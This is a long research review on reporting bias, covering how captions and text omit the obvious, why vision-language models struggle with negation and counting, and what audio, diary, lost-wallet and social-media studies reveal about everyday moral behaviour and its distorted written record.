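In February 2026, Kamath and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion about models that connect images with text. They studied four kinds of information that people leave out of captions: where things are in relation to each other, what came before or after, how many things there are, and what is absent. They searched LAION-2B for keywords such as "left of", "before" and "not", then read 100 matches of each kind to see how many described the picture, because a keyword can have another meaning, as "under" does in "jeans under $25". Words for position occurred in 0.3% of captions, but only about 0.1% of captions described a position. The corresponding estimates were 0.2% for order in time and 1.7% for counts.

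The same researchers tested OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION to match captions with pictures. When choosing among four captions that differed only in the position they described, the models were right 26% to 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On before and after, they scored 52% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did much better at counting, which is also the least rare of the four in LAION, although many of the test pictures came from LAION too.

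In the negation test, each picture came with four captions, such as "a photo of a car that is not red", and only one was true. The models chose the true caption about one time in eight, which is worse than guessing. They apparently matched the words "car" and "red" to the picture and ignored "not", which led them to the false captions.

Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, trained on collections of between 80 million and 2 billion images. More computing power made no difference to how well the models handled position or the order of events, and very little to how well they handled negation. It improved counting, but by the fitted trend, matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The researchers also tested a version whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. It did worse than the English version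 on three of the tests and four percentage points better on negation. They infer that speakers of every language omit the same things. This is plausible, but one small model is weak evidence for it.

Changing the instructions for caption writers worked much better. People captioned the same 100 photographs using one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing collections of captions (COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo), and the fourth asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many captions out of 100 included each kind.

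| Kind of information | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |

People evidently could describe what was absent, and would if asked. Asking only for longer captions was much less effective. When the researchers required at least 50 words, mentions of position and number roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions they collected mentioned an absence or what came before or after. Someone therefore has to know what is missing and ask for it specifically.

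Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a large training collection in this way, so they ran a smaller experiment. They gave LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, about 26,000 extra examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its accuracy at counting rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same amount of ordinary data, with 7% counting, brought it to 50.7%. The gain is modest, and the counting examples came from an existing dataset, not from people following the new instructions.

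### Why colours came back and counts did not

One explanation, from Kamath and colleagues, is that some concepts combine with others more easily. Black looks much the same on a pair of shoes as on a horse, so a model that has learned "black" and "horse" separately can recognise a black horse even if captions rarely mention one. "Before" has no appearance of its own, and a stadium before a game has almost nothing visible in common with a student before an exam, so a model would need examples of both.

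GPT-3 and PaLM were not trained on images, so they must have learned the colour of bananas from other text. Someone who eats a banana doesn't mention that it was yellow, but a recipe may warn against green ones, and a shop may describe a raincoat as banana yellow. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility. They compared the models with two- and three-word phrases, so their counts would not have included a typical colour described over a longer passage. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme had proposed collecting sentences in which an expectation fails, such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", because the word "but" signals what usually happens.

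This only works for facts that stay the same from one case to the next. A model can learn about ripe bananas in general from any sentence about them. But no sentence elsewhere on the web gives the number of cats in a particular photograph, so a model has to learn to count from the few captions that include counts.

Model size may also explain part of the disagreement. The largest OpenCLIP models have little more than a billion parameters, and the big gains on colour came in language models at least ten times that size. Kamath and colleagues accept that their trends might not continue at much larger scales. In their results, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 identified positions correctly 62% of the time, against 38% for the 7-billion version. OpenAI's o1, a much stronger system from 2024, reached 98% on position and 97% on before and after, but 65% on negation. OpenAI doesn't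 publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether scale or deliberate data collection made the difference. The evidence suggests that more captions of the usual kind don't help small models much, but it doesn't establish that scale can never overcome reporting bias.

A large model can probably learn some facts about conduct from text but not others. The fact that people normally wait their turn is like the colour of a banana. Complaints, apologies and rope barriers in stories all point to the same general rule, so a model will probably learn it. The proportion of customers who push in at a given bank is more like the number of cats, because it varies from place to place and hardly any text depends on it.

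### No census of moral acts

Applying these results to morality remains an inference, because there is no count of moral acts, such as promises kept or lies told, to compare with the text. The colour studies got round a similar problem by asking people, which works for bananas because everyone has seen plenty of them. Asking would work less well for theft or adultery, because most people see little of either, and their beliefs about how common these acts are may come partly from the same news that the researcher wants to check.

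Writers' reasons for leaving out the obvious apply to conduct as well as colour, and the figures on lateness and homicide are consistent with this. But moral acts differ from colours in ways that could change the size of the distortion, or even its direction. People who cheat on their taxes have reason to hide it, and text may contain too few cases of a wrong that usually stays secret, even relative to honest behaviour. Observers can also disagree about whether an act was a lie or a tactful omission, so a census would first have to settle what to count. Homicide avoids most of these problems because it usually leaves a body and leads to an official investigation, but it is too rare and too serious to represent queueing, lying or keeping promises.

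## Recordings and diaries of everyday moral life

Researchers have no complete count of moral acts, but they can sample ordinary days. Psychologists have recorded people's conversations and prompted others by phone to report what had just happened to them. Economists have handed in thousands of "lost" wallets to see who would contact the owner. None of these methods depends on anyone thinking an event is worth publishing, though each has its own gaps.

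### How often talk turns to morality

The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR) is a phone app that records snippets of sound around its wearer several times an hour, from morning to night. Psychologists used it to test the common assumption that morality comes up often in everyday talk.

They first asked 581 Americans, recruited online, how much of their conversation touched on morality. People put the figure at 25% when the question was only about morality, and at 18% when morality was one of 15 topics. The average over four versions of the question was 21.5%.

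The psychologists then turned to 50,961 transcribed snippets from 542 other Americans, who had worn the recorder for earlier research. They were participants in a meditation trial in Atlanta, breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated from a spouse, and older adults in Tucson. At least three trained students read each transcript and judged whether it had moral content. Their guide covered the virtue and the vice in each of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), so cheating counted under fairness. The psychologists added a category for "thin" morality, meaning general words such as "wrong" or "ought". The students found content from the five foundations in 3.9% of snippets, and thin morality brought the total to 4.7%.

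A fixed list of categories can miss some moral talk. In a diary study described below, the same five foundations covered only 80% of the moral events people reported, and honesty was the largest omission. But even if the students missed moral talk at that rate, the 3.9% would rise only to about 4.9%.

Compared with 4.7%, 21.5% looks like a large overestimate. The psychologists suggest that examples come to mind easily once someone asks for them, that people like to think of themselves as morally serious, and that they may confuse what they said with what they only wanted to say.

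Some of the gap, however, arises because most of the questions were about whole conversations, while the students coded snippets. If each snippet independently had a 4.7% chance of moral content, a conversation five snippets long would have a 21% chance of including some. Moral remarks tend to cluster, so the real effect is smaller, but a long conversation is still more likely to include one than a short recording. People also seem to have guessed high about everything. Fashion had the lowest average, at 8%, so the averages for the 15 topics must add up to at least 120%. Conversations can cover several topics, but that total is a reason not to read the guesses as precise shares of anyone's day.

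### Facebook posts were no more moral than talk

For their third study, the psychologists collected 111,886 private Facebook posts from volunteers recruited through a website for research on morality. Annotators labelled about 7,000 of the posts by hand, and the psychologists used these to train a program based on BERT, a small language model, to label the rest. The program found moral language in 2.2% of posts. This result goes against the idea that people moralise more in writing than in conversation, which one might expect from the trillion words in which "murdered" outnumbers "hugged".

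The Facebook labels did not include thin morality, so the fair comparison is with 3.9% of snippets, not 4.7%. The average post was also only about 29 words long, and a recording can easily contain more, which gives it more chances to include something moral. The annotators agreed with one another less than the students had, and when so few posts are moral, a small error rate can change the total considerably. But the program would have had to miss more than two in five moral posts for the true rate to reach 3.9%. The figures make it hard to maintain that all text is more moralising than talk, though they don't prove that Facebook posts are less so, word for word.

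The mix of moral concerns also differed. Fairness accounted for nearly half of the moral content on Facebook, while care dominated in speech. The posts therefore give a different picture of what people worry about than speech does, but the two groups of people also differed, so the medium may not be the only reason.

These were private updates, written for people the user knew. The psychologists chose them over tweets because politicians and campaigners on Twitter use moral language to persuade a wide audience. People gathering a pretraining corpus from the open web mostly can't access private posts, so the finding is good evidence about writing in general but weaker evidence about the text models learn from.

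### Acts that people perform by speaking

People can talk about morality without doing anything good or bad, and much decent behaviour involves no moral vocabulary. Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, used the same kind of recorder to study behaviour. They collected 19,063 sound files with audible speech from 186 people. For each file in which the wearer was talking, three coders marked which of 14 acts they heard, seven good and seven bad. The acts had to be audible and fairly common, which ruled out rescuing a drowning child and cheating on a test. The table gives some of the results. In the last column, 1 would mean the coders agreed perfectly.

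| Act | Share of recordings | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|
| Offering help or support | 16.2% | 0.51 |
| Complaining or whining | 7.8% | 0.74 |
| Showing sympathy or concern | 6.1% | 0.69 |
| Criticising | 4.6% | 0.78 |
| Showing affection | 4.2% | 0.95 |
| Thanking | 3.2% | 0.93 |
| Apologising | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| Blaming | 0.8% | 0.49 |
| Bragging | 0.3% | 0.57 |

Offers of help alone appeared in 16.2% of recordings, more than three times the share that contained moral content in the study of talk. Some of the recordings in both studies came from the same research on breast cancer patients and their partners. The coders agreed only moderately on what counted as help, so that figure is uncertain, but the difference is too large to depend on a few borderline cases. Counting moral words would badly underestimate how much morally relevant behaviour occurred.

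Good acts were also more common than bad ones. The averages add up to about 37 good acts and 15 bad ones per hundred recordings, or 21 and 15 without the doubtful category of help. The classification is debatable, though. Pessimism counted as a bad act, and one example of it was "I doubt this medication will help", in a study where many participants had cancer or arthritis. Removing remarks like that would raise the proportion of good acts further.

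People differed a great deal. One woman thanked somebody in 17.5% of her recordings, while 16 people thanked nobody in theirs. Among participants who wore the recorder on two weekends about ten weeks apart, those who did more of an act on the first weekend tended to do more of it on the second (average correlation 0.52). If such differences last, it matters which individuals write, even within a single society.

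### Help that leaves no words

These recordings all come from Americans, many of them ill or going through a separation, and audio recordings can't capture kindness done in silence. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by analysing 41 hours of video of 363 people in eight language communities as they cooked, ate, did housework and chatted. The communities include speakers of Siwu in Ghana, Cha'palaa in Ecuador and Murrinhpatha in northern Australia, as well as English, Italian, Polish and Russian speakers.

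The researchers looked for moments when one person asked for a small favour or visibly needed one, such as passing a knife across the table. They found 1,100, or one every 2.3 minutes. On average, people helped about seven times as often as they refused. In most of the languages, people usually helped without saying anything and almost never explained why. By contrast, all but two of the 75 refusals that the researchers could code for speech involved words, and about three quarters of all refusals came with a reason, such as "I'm busy".

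This is close to a direct observation of what Grice's account predicts, that people leave the expected unsaid. A transcript of the same afternoons would include nearly every refusal but, in most of the languages, omit more than half of the help. The apparent ratio of help to refusals would therefore fall by about half or more, even before anyone chose what to publish. Help would still far outnumber refusals, and a careful reader could infer some of what was missing. For example, if someone says "pass me the knife" and the conversation moves on, someone probably passed it.

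The loss would also vary by language. English and Italian speakers were more likely than speakers of the other languages to say something like "sure" as they helped. Rossi and colleagues connect this with their habit of phrasing requests as questions, which invite an answer. Two equally helpful families who spoke different languages could therefore leave different amounts of evidence of their help.

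The study covers tiny favours among friends and relatives, and excludes cases involving children. It doesn't show how people treat strangers, or what they do when helping requires a sacrifice. Cultures differed even in these small favours, with Murrinhpatha speakers ignoring requests more often than the others.

### What people do and what they hear about

Recordings can't show what a person noticed or remembered. For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues asked 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada about their experiences, signaling their phones five times a day for three days. At each signal, participants reported whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or learned about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, and described any such act in their own words.

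Of 13,240 reports, 28.9% included a good or bad act (15.3% good, 13.6% bad). Participants more often reported doing or receiving something good than something bad, but acts they had only heard about, through gossip or otherwise, were more than twice as likely to be immoral as moral.

This comparison comes about as close as any to measuring reporting bias in moral life. The same people answered the same question on the same days, and they reported a much higher share of wrongdoing in what they learned from others than in what they experienced directly. This tilt did not depend on anyone publishing anything, although the second-hand category mixes private gossip with news and social media, which may well differ.

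Participants probably overstated how many good acts they had done, because people flatter themselves and forget their own misdeeds. But they also reported receiving more good treatment than bad, and this bias explains less of that result, because a woman whose colleague was rude to her has no reason to hide it. The recordings support the same conclusion without relying on self-report.

Second-hand knowledge would also lean towards wrongdoing because news of one serious crime can reach thousands of people, while a favour usually affects only one or two. This would happen even if nobody preferred to pass on bad news. Either cause would skew estimates of how people behave in much the same way.

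What people hear also depends on their company and habits. Religious and non-religious participants reported doing immoral things about equally often, but religious participants heard about fewer immoral acts. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that religious participants may choose sources that expose them to fewer such acts.

Diaries have their own reporting bias. Each participant decided what counted as a moral act, and someone who had just waited quietly in a bank would probably have ticked "none of the above". The 71% of reports without an event must include many hours of keeping promises, taking turns and leaving other people's property alone. The 28.9% is the share of hours in which something stood out as moral. Because each report covers a whole hour, this figure doesn't contradict the 4.7% for snippets of conversation.

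### Lost wallets

Honesty about other people's money is hard to record and easy to exaggerate in a diary, so economists have tested it with a field experiment. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. At the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office, an assistant said he had found the wallet on the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent cases containing a key, a grocery list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45, and others held no money. The economists counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days.

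Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the economists also put $94.15 in some wallets, and the rate rose again. Security cameras and bystanders made little difference to the pattern, so fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain it. Employees who reported wallets also returned nearly all the cash, with more than 98% of the money coming back in the wallets that the economists checked.

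Removing the key, which was valuable only to the owner, lowered the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points, so employees reported wallets partly out of concern for the owner. In surveys, people said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. Cohn and colleagues conclude that a larger sum made keeping the wallet more tempting but also made it harder for employees to go on seeing themselves as honest.

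They also asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the results for the United States.

| Money in the wallet | Reported in the US, UK and Poland | Public's prediction | Economists' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists expected the rate to rise with the amount. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Cohn said that people wrongly assume others are selfish. His claim fits the direction of the public's predictions, but not their overall level. The public's three predictions average 64%, slightly more than the 60% average for the three countries, because people were far too optimistic about empty wallets.

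Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2025), in *Caring and sharing*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, make a stronger claim, that people are far too pessimistic about the kindness of others. Survey respondents in Toronto put the chance of getting a lost wallet back at 23%, but more than 80% of wallets came back in an experiment there. They also calculate that the return rate in the 40-country experiment was 1.8 times what people expected. That comparison is rather loose, because the survey question was about a stranger who finds a wallet, whereas Cohn's assistants handed theirs to staff behind a counter, who may feel that dealing with lost property is part of the job. A better match is an experiment with 200 wallets dropped in 20 North American cities. Two thirds came back, about double the rate American respondents expected from a stranger.

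So people do seem to underestimate strangers, at least in North America, but none of these studies shows why. Regularly hearing second-hand stories about wrongdoing would produce this pessimism, and so would believing that everyone is motivated by money.

People are roughly right about how countries rank, even though they get the level wrong. Reporting rates in the 40-country experiment ranged from 14% to 76%, and Helliwell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between these rates and the returns that each country's residents expected from strangers.

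The experiment also shows that such honesty leaves little text. Each honest employee wrote an email to one stranger, but it would never have reached an archive or a public web page. The employees who kept a wallet presumably wrote nothing. A collection of public text from the same week in the same cities would probably contain no trace of either group, even though they differed on something most people care about.

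One weakness of the measure is that an employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back would count as not having reported it. Local custom may affect how many employees do this. A follow-up, *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*, makes a similar point in its title. Some of the range from 14% to 76% could therefore reflect different ideas about what an honest person does with lost property.

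Field experiments can also track change, which counts of complaints do badly. Helliwell and colleagues cite research in 24 American cities on whether people would help a stranger, for example by picking up dropped papers. The share who helped fell from 53% in 1994 to 49% in 2005. In another experiment, people's willingness to post lost letters fell by 10% between 2001 and 2011 in the United States but not in Canada.

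## Studies of news and social media

Millions of people write about right and wrong where anyone can read it, and several choices shape what readers see. A user decides to post, other users decide whether to share the post, and an editor at a news site picks the headline. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these choices one at a time, mostly in the United States and mostly on Twitter (now X).

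### Who does the posting

In the summer of 2021, the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter produced 97% of all tweets by American adults. The figure comes from Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, for which researchers asked survey respondents for their account names and then followed 917 public accounts for three months. A typical user in the active quarter posted 65 times a month, while a typical user in the other three quarters posted nothing. Of the active users' posts, 14% were original tweets, 33% were replies, and 49% were retweets, which repeat somebody else's words.

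Bestvater (2024) used the same method in *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok* and found that the most active quarter of American adults on TikTok made 98% of the public videos. About half of the users had never posted a video.

Even if a few prolific users write most of the posts, those posts would represent everyone's fairly well if the users were a random draw from the population. Bestvater found that TikTok users who had posted did not differ significantly from the rest in gender, party or education. Twitter's heavy users also resembled its light users in most respects except age. Among heavy users, 44% were under 30, compared with 20% of light users.

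The pattern is very different for political tweets. According to The Media Leader's *Pew*, a trade-press summary of Pew Research Center data from 2020 and 2021, people aged 50 and over made up 24% of American adults on Twitter but wrote 78% of the political tweets, about 11 times as many per head as younger users. The group that writes most of a platform's text can therefore change with the subject, so checking who writes tweets overall gives little information about who writes the moral and political ones.

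Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel (2024), in *Morality in the anthropocene*, cite a finding that 10% of users write 97% of the political posts on Twitter. They conclude that less than 3% of posts represent the political opinions of roughly 90% of the population. This understates the skew, because only about 23% of American adults used Twitter, so that 10% of users would be between 2% and 3% of adults.

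*Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 Morning Consult survey in which 33% of American social media users said they posted at least daily, which fits poorly with the findings above. But the survey covered social media in general, where a post can be a photo shared only with relatives, and people may overstate how often they post. Pew's researchers counted actual tweets and videos, so their figures are better evidence about public text.

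Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used two national election surveys to study who posts about politics. Respondents rated how warmly they felt towards each main party on a scale from 0 to 100, and Törnberg used the gap between the two ratings to measure affective polarization. On both Facebook and Twitter, people with a wider gap posted about politics more often. Between 2020 and 2024, people at every level of polarization cut back on political posts, but the most polarized still posted most.

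In 2020 Democrats led Republicans on Twitter by about 45 percentage points in political posts. By 2024 Republicans had a small lead, even though slightly more of the site's users were still Democrats. The exact swing is uncertain because Törnberg had to convert answers such as "multiple times per day" into rough numbers of posts. Even so, moral complaints collected from Twitter in 2020 and 2024 would have come from largely different people.

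These results don't settle whether the internet makes people hostile. Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel discuss an objection from Bor and Petersen, who found that people are about as hostile online as they are offline, which suggests that the internet mainly makes hostile people easier to see. Robertson and her co-authors reply that greater visibility is enough to make the online world more hostile than the one people are used to. Both positions have much the same implication for using posts to study moral practice. Posts may accurately record how a few people behave, but it is a mistake to take those few for the majority. Robertson and Van Bavel make this argument at more length in a review with del Rosario. In *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*, an interview with Van Bavel for American public television, Yang, Young and Vela reported that the researchers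 compare social media to a funhouse mirror.

### Moral language and sharing

A post also reaches more readers if other users share it. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 messages on three polarizing issues (gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change). They used word lists to count moral-emotional words, such as "shame", which express both a moral judgement and a feeling. Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion.

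Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, doubted that a correlation between moral-emotional words and sharing meant much. They tested how well the number of these words in a tweet predicted sharing in data not used to fit the model. It did no better than a deliberately absurd alternative, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared. They argued that almost any feature can turn out to be related to sharing in huge, noisy collections of posts.

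Brady, Rathje and colleagues, in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion*, answered with a preregistered direct replication on a sample of 849,266. They also pooled results from other laboratories and estimated an increase in sharing of about 13% per word. The correlation is therefore less likely to be an accident of one dataset, but these results don't show that the words cause the sharing. People may use stronger language about bigger events, and would have shared posts about those events anyway.

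Even the original 20% is a modest effect. Suppose that one tweet in ten contains a single moral-emotional word and the others contain none. If tweets with the word get 20% more retweets, they will make up about 12% of all retweets instead of 10%. A tweet with three such words would get about 73% more, and the platform's ranking may add to that. But this kind of sharing changes the mix of text far less than do the habits of the few people who write most of it.

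Sharing can also affect what people write next. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, roughly anger and disgust at a moral violation. Users who got more likes and retweets than usual for an outraged tweet tended to express more outrage later. That later outrage might have reflected a worsening political crisis, but in experiments with a simulated Twitter, participants also learned to choose outraged posts when the experimenters rewarded those posts with likes.

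People in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage overall, but users in moderate networks were more responsive to the rewards. Some of the anger in public text therefore comes from fairly moderate users who have learned what their audience likes, not only from a fixed minority of angry people. This finding also fits poorly with Bor and Petersen's view, although people could learn to sound angrier without becoming more hostile.

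On private Facebook pages, where users wrote mainly for people they knew, only 2.2% of posts contained moral language. Public posts may be more moralising because strangers reward moral language, or because different people write them. None of these studies compared the same people's public and private posts.

### Why bad news wins

Headlines allow a cleaner test than tweets, because an editor can show different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen readers. The American site Upworthy did this thousands of times between 2013 and 2015. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed about 105,000 of Upworthy's headlines, which had received 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

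Because the story stayed the same, the difference can't be due to worse events attracting more interest, as the Twitter correlations could be. Sad words attracted clicks, while angry words made no clear difference. This doesn't fit the view that outrage drives all attention online, though Upworthy was known for heart-warming stories and its readers may have been unusual.

An increase of 2.3% is tiny for one headline. It matters more if editors run such tests daily and keep the winning headlines, since they would gradually learn to write gloomier ones. Upworthy's records of what readers clicked on don't show how much its writers changed in response.

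Bad news could dominate even if no editor tried to attract clicks. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on Gwern.net, points out that if something has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening to a given person in a month, it will happen about eight times a month in a world of eight billion people. A worldwide press can therefore fill every page with true stories that are all freak events. Ten anecdotes about bad behaviour in a village of 100 people are some evidence of what the village is like, but ten drawn from the whole world are almost no evidence of what people in general are like.

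If the essay is right, this selection gets stronger as the population and its media grow, so a larger collection of news would be a worse guide to typical conduct, however careful the reporters were. I think the essay goes too far in treating the anecdotes as nearly worthless, because they remain good evidence of what shocks people. Its remedy, which newspapers are unlikely to try, is to give events space in proportion to their frequency. For example, if one murder gets a headline, a year with 50 fewer murders should get 50 headlines.

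The psychologist Molly Crockett reanalysed the phone diaries of moral and immoral acts that Hofmann and colleagues had collected. According to Robertson and colleagues, she found that people were more likely to learn about immoral acts online than from print, television and radio combined. Acts they learned about online also made them angrier than acts they encountered in person.

Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel infer that the online acts were more extreme. This is likely, since people rarely post about minor wrongs. But the way people describe an act online might also make it seem worse, and the diary data aren't enough to separate the two effects. The diaries are also more than ten years old, so the share of wrongdoing that people hear about online could be quite different now.

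### What readers conclude

Readers may also see more anger in a post than its author felt. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, contacted Twitter users within 15 minutes of their tweeting about a heated political topic and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets without the authors' names and guessed how the authors had felt. The table shows how much higher the guesses were than the authors' ratings, on a seven-point scale.

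| Study | Authors | Readers | Outrage | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | 133 | 110 | +0.59 | −0.13 |
| October 2020 | 200 | 190 | +0.58 | −0.17 |
| October tweets, new readers | 200 | 350 | +0.62 | −0.06 |

The differences in happiness were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers who followed politics more on social media overestimated outrage by more, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

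Brady and his colleagues could not fully tell whether authors had exaggerated their anger in writing or readers had read too much into the words. Authors might also have played down their anger when a university researcher wrote to ask about it. The psychologists lean towards misreading as the main cause, because readers' habits predicted the error and several facts about the authors did not. The cause matters to anyone who treats text as a record of feeling, because a more careful reader could avoid misreading, but if authors exaggerate, the record itself overstates their anger.

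In another experiment, Brady and colleagues built two imitation Twitter feeds whose authors had reported the same amount of outrage. One feed contained tweets whose outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated, and the other contained tweets they had judged more accurately. Participants rated the first group of users at 5.82 out of 7 for outrage and the second at 3.53. Much of that gap was expected because of how the experimenters had chosen the tweets. But 5.82 was also higher than 5.30, the average rating for the same tweets when people judged them one by one, which suggests that people give the angriest posts extra weight when they judge a whole group.

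Participants who saw the first feed also thought outrage was more acceptable in that group. They estimated that its members felt much colder towards the other party, at about 16 on a 100-point scale, compared with 48 for the second feed. They had therefore inferred an injunctive norm from a few posts, much as researchers infer a society's values from its text.

In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) told people about a study that had used a program to find severely toxic comments on Reddit. They then asked what share of active accounts had posted at least one such comment in 18 months. Across three surveys with 1,090 Americans in total, the average guess was about 41%, while the study's figure was 3.1%.

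Participants were much better at estimating how much these accounts posted than how many there were. In the first survey, they thought the accounts that had posted something toxic produced 38% of everything on Reddit, toxic or not, and the true share was 33%. They had apparently noticed how much these users wrote and assumed there were many of them. Participants in the second survey also understood the definition of toxic and sorted examples very accurately, yet they still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted toxic comments.

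The 3.1% figure depends on a strict threshold, which counted a comment as toxic only if the program predicted that at least nine in ten people would call it toxic. Lee and colleagues also reanalysed the data with looser thresholds.

| People expected to call the comment toxic | Accounts with at least one such comment |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 3.1% |
| 8 in 10 | 13.9% |
| 7 in 10 | 20.6% |
| 6 in 10 | 29.4% |
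| 5 in 10 | 33.1% |

At the loosest threshold, the guesses were only about eight points too high. People also tend to overestimate any small share, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the error may have nothing to do with social media. Prolific users also have more chances to be counted as toxic. If every comment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being toxic, someone who wrote ten would have a 1% chance of being counted, and someone who wrote 2,000 would have an 86% chance. The headline figure therefore probably exaggerates the contrast between a few toxic users and a decent majority.

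### The belief that morality is declining

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) gathered American surveys going back to 1949 and found that majorities usually said morality was declining. Lee and colleagues note that the belief is found in at least 60 countries. But when pollsters asked about the present, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before, the answers barely changed over the years. Mastroianni and Gilbert argue that if people had been getting worse for decades, those answers should have got worse too.

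Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation for why people perceive moral decline has two parts. People hear more about bad acts than good ones, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time. If this is right, people should see less decline among those they know personally and in the years before they were born, which they can't remember. Mastroianni and Gilbert found both patterns.

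A sceptic could answer that people rate others against what they have come to expect. If standards slipped along with conduct, ratings would stay level while morality declined. Questions about specific acts are less open to this objection, though what counts as respect may also change. The field experiments on helping strangers and posting lost letters don't depend on anyone's opinion, and they found that such help fell slightly in the United States between the 1990s and about 2011. This is far from a general collapse, but it suggests that the belief in moral decline is exaggerated rather than entirely false.

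Social media may help maintain the belief in moral decline, though it can't have created it, since pollsters were already recording that belief in 1949. In their third survey, Lee and colleagues told half of the participants how few Reddit accounts post toxic comments, and had the other half read about Reddit's history. Those who learned the true figures saw slightly less moral decline in the country, but they were no less cynical about people in general and no more trusting.

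### Why language models are a different case

These experiments studied people, and their results apply only partly to language models. The finding that authorship is concentrated applies directly, because it describes the text itself. If a tenth of users write nearly all the political posts on a site, any model trained on those posts learns mostly from that tenth. Rewards for outrage also change what people write, so they affect the text before any model is trained on it.

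Human readers also have biases that a model may not share. A person scrolls past dull posts, stops at a shocking one and may remember it for years, whereas pretraining includes both kinds of post. Training does change a model more after a word to which it assigned a low probability, but a word can be improbable without being upsetting. Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation has no obvious counterpart in a model, because nothing in the training procedure corresponds to a bad memory becoming less upsetting over time. Models also don't normally receive posts in the order in which a platform ranks them for users, though engineers may favour popular pages when they build a corpus.

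A base model also has no experience of its own to compare with its training text, which often doesn't show that a hundred angry comments came from the same account. A model might therefore make a mistake similar to the one people made about Reddit, but finding that mistake in people is no evidence that models make it. A model could instead learn that angry language is typical of political tweets but not of letters to a landlord. Researchers would have to test models directly.

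Pluralistic ignorance would mislead any learner that takes stated opinions at face value. It occurs when most members of a group privately dislike a norm but go along with it because they think everyone else supports it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* applies the idea to machines. A robot that learned norms from what such people said would follow rules that many of them wished to abandon. Public outrage might produce a similarly misleading written record if moderate users stay silent because they think everyone else is angry.

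### Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum

Users of the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Commenters vote on one another's verdicts, and the most popular one becomes the official answer. The forum attracts researchers because each post comes with a story, a judgement and usually the reasons for it, while most other text about everyday morality lacks at least one of these.

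*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) sorted the posts into 47 topics. Most dilemmas combined at least two, such as family and money, and some arose from combinations of topics that are nearly neutral on their own. The verdicts didn't follow in any simple way from the moral concerns in the stories.

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. The most common dilemmas concerned what people owe each other because of a relationship, which moral psychologists have studied relatively little. Commenters condemned dishonesty most widely. Politeness came up more in conflicts with strangers and acquaintances, while breaches of a relationship came up more among people who were close. The mix of dilemmas changed when the pandemic changed whom people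 spent time with.

These findings improve on the invented cases in philosophy papers, and they suggest that online moral text covers more than politics and scandal. But the posts are a selective record. People post only when they doubt who was right or want strangers to take their side. The forum's rules also exclude posts about violence and about ending a relationship, so the posts under-represent some of the most serious conflicts.

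Readers also hear only the poster's side. Commenters find most posters not at fault, perhaps because people who know they behaved badly don't ask, or because those who ask tell the story in their own favour. Some posts may be fiction, and nobody can check most of them. The share of posters whom commenters find at fault therefore doesn't show how often people behave badly in such conflicts.

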